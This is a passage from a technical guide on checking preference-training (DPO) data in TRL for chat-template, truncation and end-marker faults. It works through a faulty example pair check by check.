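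Trainers need to count the truncated chosen responses, the truncated rejected responses, and the pairs in which only one response lost its ending. The third count can reveal a problem even when the first two rates are equal. If the length limit cuts off 20% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, anywhere from 0% to 40% of the pairs could have an end marker on only one side.

Truncation faults occasionally show up in the logs. jdebaer, in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, describes a case in which TRL 0.16.0 padded short answers on the right and then kept only the last 1,024 positions. If a short answer was in the same batch as a very long one, only its padding remained. There were then no tokens to average over, so the log recorded NaN ("not a number"). Hugging Face has since deprecated this truncation mode and now asks people who write their own batching code to truncate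 before padding.

A simple classifier can look for one-sided faults that nobody thought to count. It receives the two responses without their words, as a list of features such as the first and last tokens, the number of special tokens, leading spaces and think tags. Its task is to guess which response is the chosen one. If a fault affects a share $f$ of the pairs, always on the same side, and the classifier has to guess on the rest, its accuracy is

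$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}.$$

If a fault affected 30% of pairs, a classifier that guesses the preferred response from formatting would be right 65% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error around 50% is 1.6 points, so that result would be unmistakable. A fault in 2% of pairs would give 51% and go unnoticed. The classifier shouldn't use length or lists as features, because annotators may really prefer longer or more structured answers.

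The last check before training uses the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen responses. Trainers can format the same hundred responses in the intended template and in a different one, then compare the average log-probability per token over the words of the answer. This is more useful than looking at the values for one template, because some answers are harder to predict than others and no general threshold separates good values from bad ones. If the intended template gives the lower average, the reference model may not have been trained on it. The end marker needs a separate comparison, because even a probability as low as the $10^{-11}$ that Yang and colleagues found for an untrained marker can have little effect on an average over hundreds of tokens.

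TRL records the log-probability of the chosen responses and how often the model's top prediction matches the next token in them. At the first step, these values are the same for the reference model, because the policy is still identical to it. By default, TRL logs every ten steps but not at the first, so users have to turn on first-step logging to get the exact starting values.

### Checks on the finished model

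A developer should test the trained model with no system message, with the one planned for deployment, and with an altered version that asks for a visible change, such as another language or a persona. Asking for a persona exposed the SmolLM3 fault, which had not shown up in the benchmarks. Running the same prompts on the SFT model shows whether preference training caused a problem or the problem was already there. The length limit should be generous, and the share of answers that reach it directly measures how often the model fails to end its answers.

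Developers should save the template and tokenizer files with the checkpoint, along with the library's version number and the model repository's exact revision identifier. TRL may have replaced the template during training, so the saved template should be the one that produced the training text. It also helps to save one formatted conversation with its token IDs, so that anyone who loads the model later can format the same conversation and compare the results.

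| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read decoded examples | Missing or repeated prompts, foreign markers, deleted reasoning | Rare faults, different tokens with the same text | Documented |
| Count BOS and end markers | Duplicates, missing endings | Markers in the wrong place | Documented for BOS in evaluation prompts, otherwise inferred |
| Compare with the server's tokens | Different templates, spaces or newlines | A mistake that both programs share | Documented |
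| Count truncation on each side | Endings that the length limit removed | Answers already cut off when sampled | Inferred |
| Classify pairs by format alone | Any common one-sided difference among its features | Faults that both responses share | Inferred |
| Compare reference log-probabilities | A format or end marker new to the model | A familiar format that the server doesn't use | Inferred |
| Vary the system message | Ignored instructions, unrequested personas, answers that don't stop | Behaviour that only an untested message triggers | Documented |
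| Store the template's version | Later changes to the template or tokenizer | A template that was wrong from the start | Storing the template is documented, the rest inferred |

### One faulty pair, check by check

The sky example can show how these checks work together. The code in *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?* applies the chat template separately to the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Suppose someone uses it with the Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct template, which adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant." to any list of messages that doesn't start with one. Each response is a list of one assistant message, so the template adds this default before both responses.

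For a one-sided fault, suppose the chosen answer is "It is blue during the day." and the length limit cuts off only its end marker and the newline after it. The rejected answer, "It is green.", is shorter and fits completely.

| Piece of the training text | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| System turn: "Answer in one short sentence." | Yes | Yes |
| User turn: "What color is the sky?" | Yes | Yes |
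| System turn: "You are a helpful assistant." | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant header and answer | Yes | Yes |
| End marker after the answer | No | Yes |

The loss starts at 0.693 and can fall quickly as the model learns to avoid the end marker after the rejected answer. Under plain DPO, the extra system turn cancels between the two responses, so it doesn't show in the training curves.

Trainers can spot both faults by reading the decoded text. The second system turn is obvious, and the missing end marker is noticeable if the decoder prints special tokens.

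Counting end markers gives a misleading result because the mask treats everything after the user's turn as the response, including the default system turn, which has its own end marker. The rejected response therefore has two end markers. The chosen response has one, which is the correct number, so it passes even though that marker belongs to the system turn and the answer has none. It is better to check that an end marker comes directly after the answer.

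Comparing the training text with the server's text shows where the formatting goes wrong. Both have the same system and user turns, followed by a marker that opens a new turn. The next word is "assistant" in the server's text but "system" in the training text.

The truncation count shows that only the chosen response lost its ending. The classifier can't learn anything from a single pair, but if 30% of the dataset had this fault, it could reach the 65% accuracy calculated above. The reference model should give very low probabilities at the start of both responses, because a system turn almost never follows a user's question. Those few tokens could go unnoticed in an average over a long answer, so it helps to print the probability of each token.

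The effect on the finished model is harder to predict. The model might keep generating past the end of its answers, and it might follow the developer's system message less reliably because a default message always came after it in training. An added SFT term would also train the model to write the default system turn. Storing the template's version wouldn't help, because the fault is in the code, which applied a correct template to the wrong lists.

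The user can fix the pair by keeping the row as messages, letting the trainer format each conversation as a whole, and either raising the length limit or removing pairs that exceed it. The training text then matches the server's text up to the answer, and each answer has its own end marker. The first loss is 0.693 both before and after the fix, so only the other checks can confirm that it worked.
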